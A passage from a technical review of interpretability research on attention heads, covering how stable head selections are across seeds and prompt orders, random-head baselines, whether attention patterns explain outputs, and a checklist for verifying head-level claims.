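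In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained six copies of a 51-million-parameter model, each from a different random start, to recall a code word from earlier in the text. In one copy, ablating four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while ablating four others in that layer changed nothing. In the other five copies, Xu's method selected heads from the last three of the eight layers. The copies may differ less than this suggests, because in one of those five, ablating the selected heads lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, while ablating the same four first-layer heads as in the first copy lowered it to 25.1%. That second drop could instead reflect general damage to the first layer, since Xu reports no test of other first-layer heads in that copy.

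This limits how far a reading of one model applies to another, though it doesn't count against the reading itself. Head L15H14, for example, need not have the same role in a Llama retrained from scratch. Moderate further training seems less of a problem. Xu found the same five induction heads in a 124-million-parameter model before and after further training on a second collection of web text.

The order of a prompt's contents can also change which heads a method selects. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M sequences of 200 symbols, with either 50 or 150 Bs and the rest Cs. They measured how the number of Bs changed the model's preference between two answer words. For each ordering of the symbols, they selected up to 12 heads whose ablation removed this effect and whose patched outputs reproduced it.

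| Order of the symbols | Heads selected | Effect removed by ablating them | Effect removed by random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 2.0% |
| All Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 4.3% |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 6.1% |
| Random | about 7 | 86.6% | 6.9% |

In a second comparison, they selected eight heads for each order and patched them in prompts with another order. The results ranged from −0.84 to +0.89, where 1 means patching reproduces the effect exactly and 0 means it is no better than doing nothing. So patching a set of heads that explains the response to one order can be worse than doing nothing for another. The evidence is narrow, however, because in three of the four orders all prompts with the same number of Bs are identical, so the selection for each of those orders rests on a single pair of prompts.

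The heads carried over in part to real sentences. The model read 16 short reports and had to decide which of two states more of them supported. Ablating eight heads chosen on symbols alone, with "yes" and "no" as the answers, lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating heads chosen on the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points, and ablating random heads lowered it by 0.8.

### Random heads are not always harmless

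A comparison with random heads, usually the same number drawn from the same layers, should show how much damage any ablation of that size would do. Xu found that a single draw can be badly misleading. Without ablation, Pythia 1B completed repeated pairs of random tokens correctly 4.05% of the time. Ablating one random set of 11 heads raised this to 36.05%. Eight further sets averaged 8.02%, ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu tested several explanations for the increase, but none held up.

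Accuracy varied less in two other models. In OLMo 1B, it stayed between 0.75% and 1.95% across the eight further random sets, compared with a normal accuracy of 1.00%. In OLMoE, it ranged from 3.85% to 15.60%, compared with a normal 4.80%. Xu recommends at least five random sets when the effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction, and considers one enough when the effect is small. One set seems too few even then, because a single draw in Pythia 1B could easily have given an accuracy near 4% and suggested that random ablation has no effect.

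Five sets show how much results vary, but not whether an effect is rare. If $k$ of $R$ random sets have an effect at least as large as the chosen heads, a standard estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+R}.$$

With five random sets, $p$ cannot fall below 1/6, or 17%. Reaching 5% takes at least 19 sets. Comparing L15H14 and L15H3 with all 435 pairs of other heads in their layer could give a $p$ as low as 0.2%.

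Beating random heads also does not show that the chosen heads are specific to a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the most important heads and MLPs for each of six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the task's own set did more damage than ablating random components. But ablating another task's set did almost as much damage, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under another. MLPs made up a large part of these sets, and nearly all of the components in some models, so this is only indirect evidence about heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the few heads that the tasks shared had general-purpose roles, which may also be true of the two heads that AHR strengthened on every task.

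### Does an attention pattern explain a head?

In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. As Kadem and Zheng recount, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could give the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found that attention agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reaches its output. Attention weights can still be informative, but showing that they explain a prediction faithfully requires a separate test.

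The formula for a head shows how both sides can be right. Suppose two "Phishing" labels in a prompt have the same vector after multiplication by $W_V$. Weights of 0.8 and 0.1 on them give the same output as 0.45 and 0.45, because only the sum of the weights matters, so the exact split doesn't explain the output. But a head with no weight on a token cannot take anything from that position, so a pattern can rule out positions as sources of information. This doesn't always rule out the original token as a source, because earlier layers may have copied its information to other positions. A head that attends to a label, for instance, may be using information from the example before it.

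To measure how much the attention pattern contributes, the study of symbol order patched where the selected heads attended separately from what they read and wrote. For three of the four orders, patching only what the heads read and wrote reproduced the effect with scores of 0.85 to 0.92, while patching only the attention gave 0.12 to 0.35. When all Cs came first, attention mattered slightly more, at 0.72 against 0.61. Attention plots would have missed most of what these heads do for the other three orders, but not for this one.

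### Finding a function and editing it

Knowing which component performs a function does not necessarily tell researchers where to edit the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with facts stored in GPT-J, comparing how strongly patching linked a fact to each layer with how well an edit to that layer's MLP changed the fact. The two were almost unrelated, and the choice of layer by itself predicted the edit's success far better than the patching results did.

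Their experiments concerned MLPs, but LoFiT's results suggest the same for heads, since its offsets worked nearly as well on random heads as on selected ones. An edit that adds new information can work in many places, because later layers will read whatever it puts in the residual stream. The original localisation may still be right, because editing tests where the model can be changed, whereas patching tests which components carry the information now.

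AHR should depend more on location than these methods do, because it can only rescale a head's existing output. Even so, if doubling a head's output improves accuracy, the head is a useful place to intervene but may not be where the unmodified model performs the task.

### Other inputs and larger models

A head's role found on one kind of text may be incomplete or wrong elsewhere. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads of the Mary-and-John circuit also copy names in ordinary text while the main heads are intact, so "backup" describes them only on the original sentences. Xu found that ablating a single head in Pythia-410M halved the model's accuracy at induction. The head attends mainly to the first token, which would usually suggest that it does little, but it also has a strong second role that explains the drop. Other heads cancel the right answer on one task and support it on another.

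Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer, because the experiments require access to a model's activations and often thousands of runs. Some findings, such as function vectors, extend to models with about 70 billion parameters, but others, such as the relative importance of induction heads and FV heads, change with size. There is little reason to assume that a head's role in a small model predicts what happens in the leading models of 2026.

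### How to check a reading

Someone who believes that a few heads support in-context learning in a particular model could test the claim as follows:

1. **Repeat the fit.** Train the weights at least ten times with different seeds, training examples and example orders. Keep the heads whose weights have the same sign in most runs. If two heads take turns, treat them as one group.
2. **Use fresh tasks.** Measure the effect on datasets that played no part in choosing the heads, with new labels and prompt wording. Include prompts without examples, since a head that helps equally there is not specific to learning from examples.
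3. **Compare with other heads.** Draw at least 19 random sets of the same size from the same layers, and report the whole range of results. Add heads chosen for an unrelated task, to separate specific heads from generally important ones.
4. **Weaken and strengthen.** Try several weights, such as −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, on the same prompts. If ablation has little effect, remove the heads again together with likely backups. If strengthening helps but ablation does no harm even then, the heads are a good place to edit the model but probably not something it relies on.
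5. **Compare with independent scores.** Compute induction and FV scores on separate prompts, and check whether the same heads rank high. Disagreement is common and does not settle which score is right. In Li and Subramani's experiments, two scoring methods applied to the same task shared only 23% of the components that either selected, while one of them shared 56% between different tasks.
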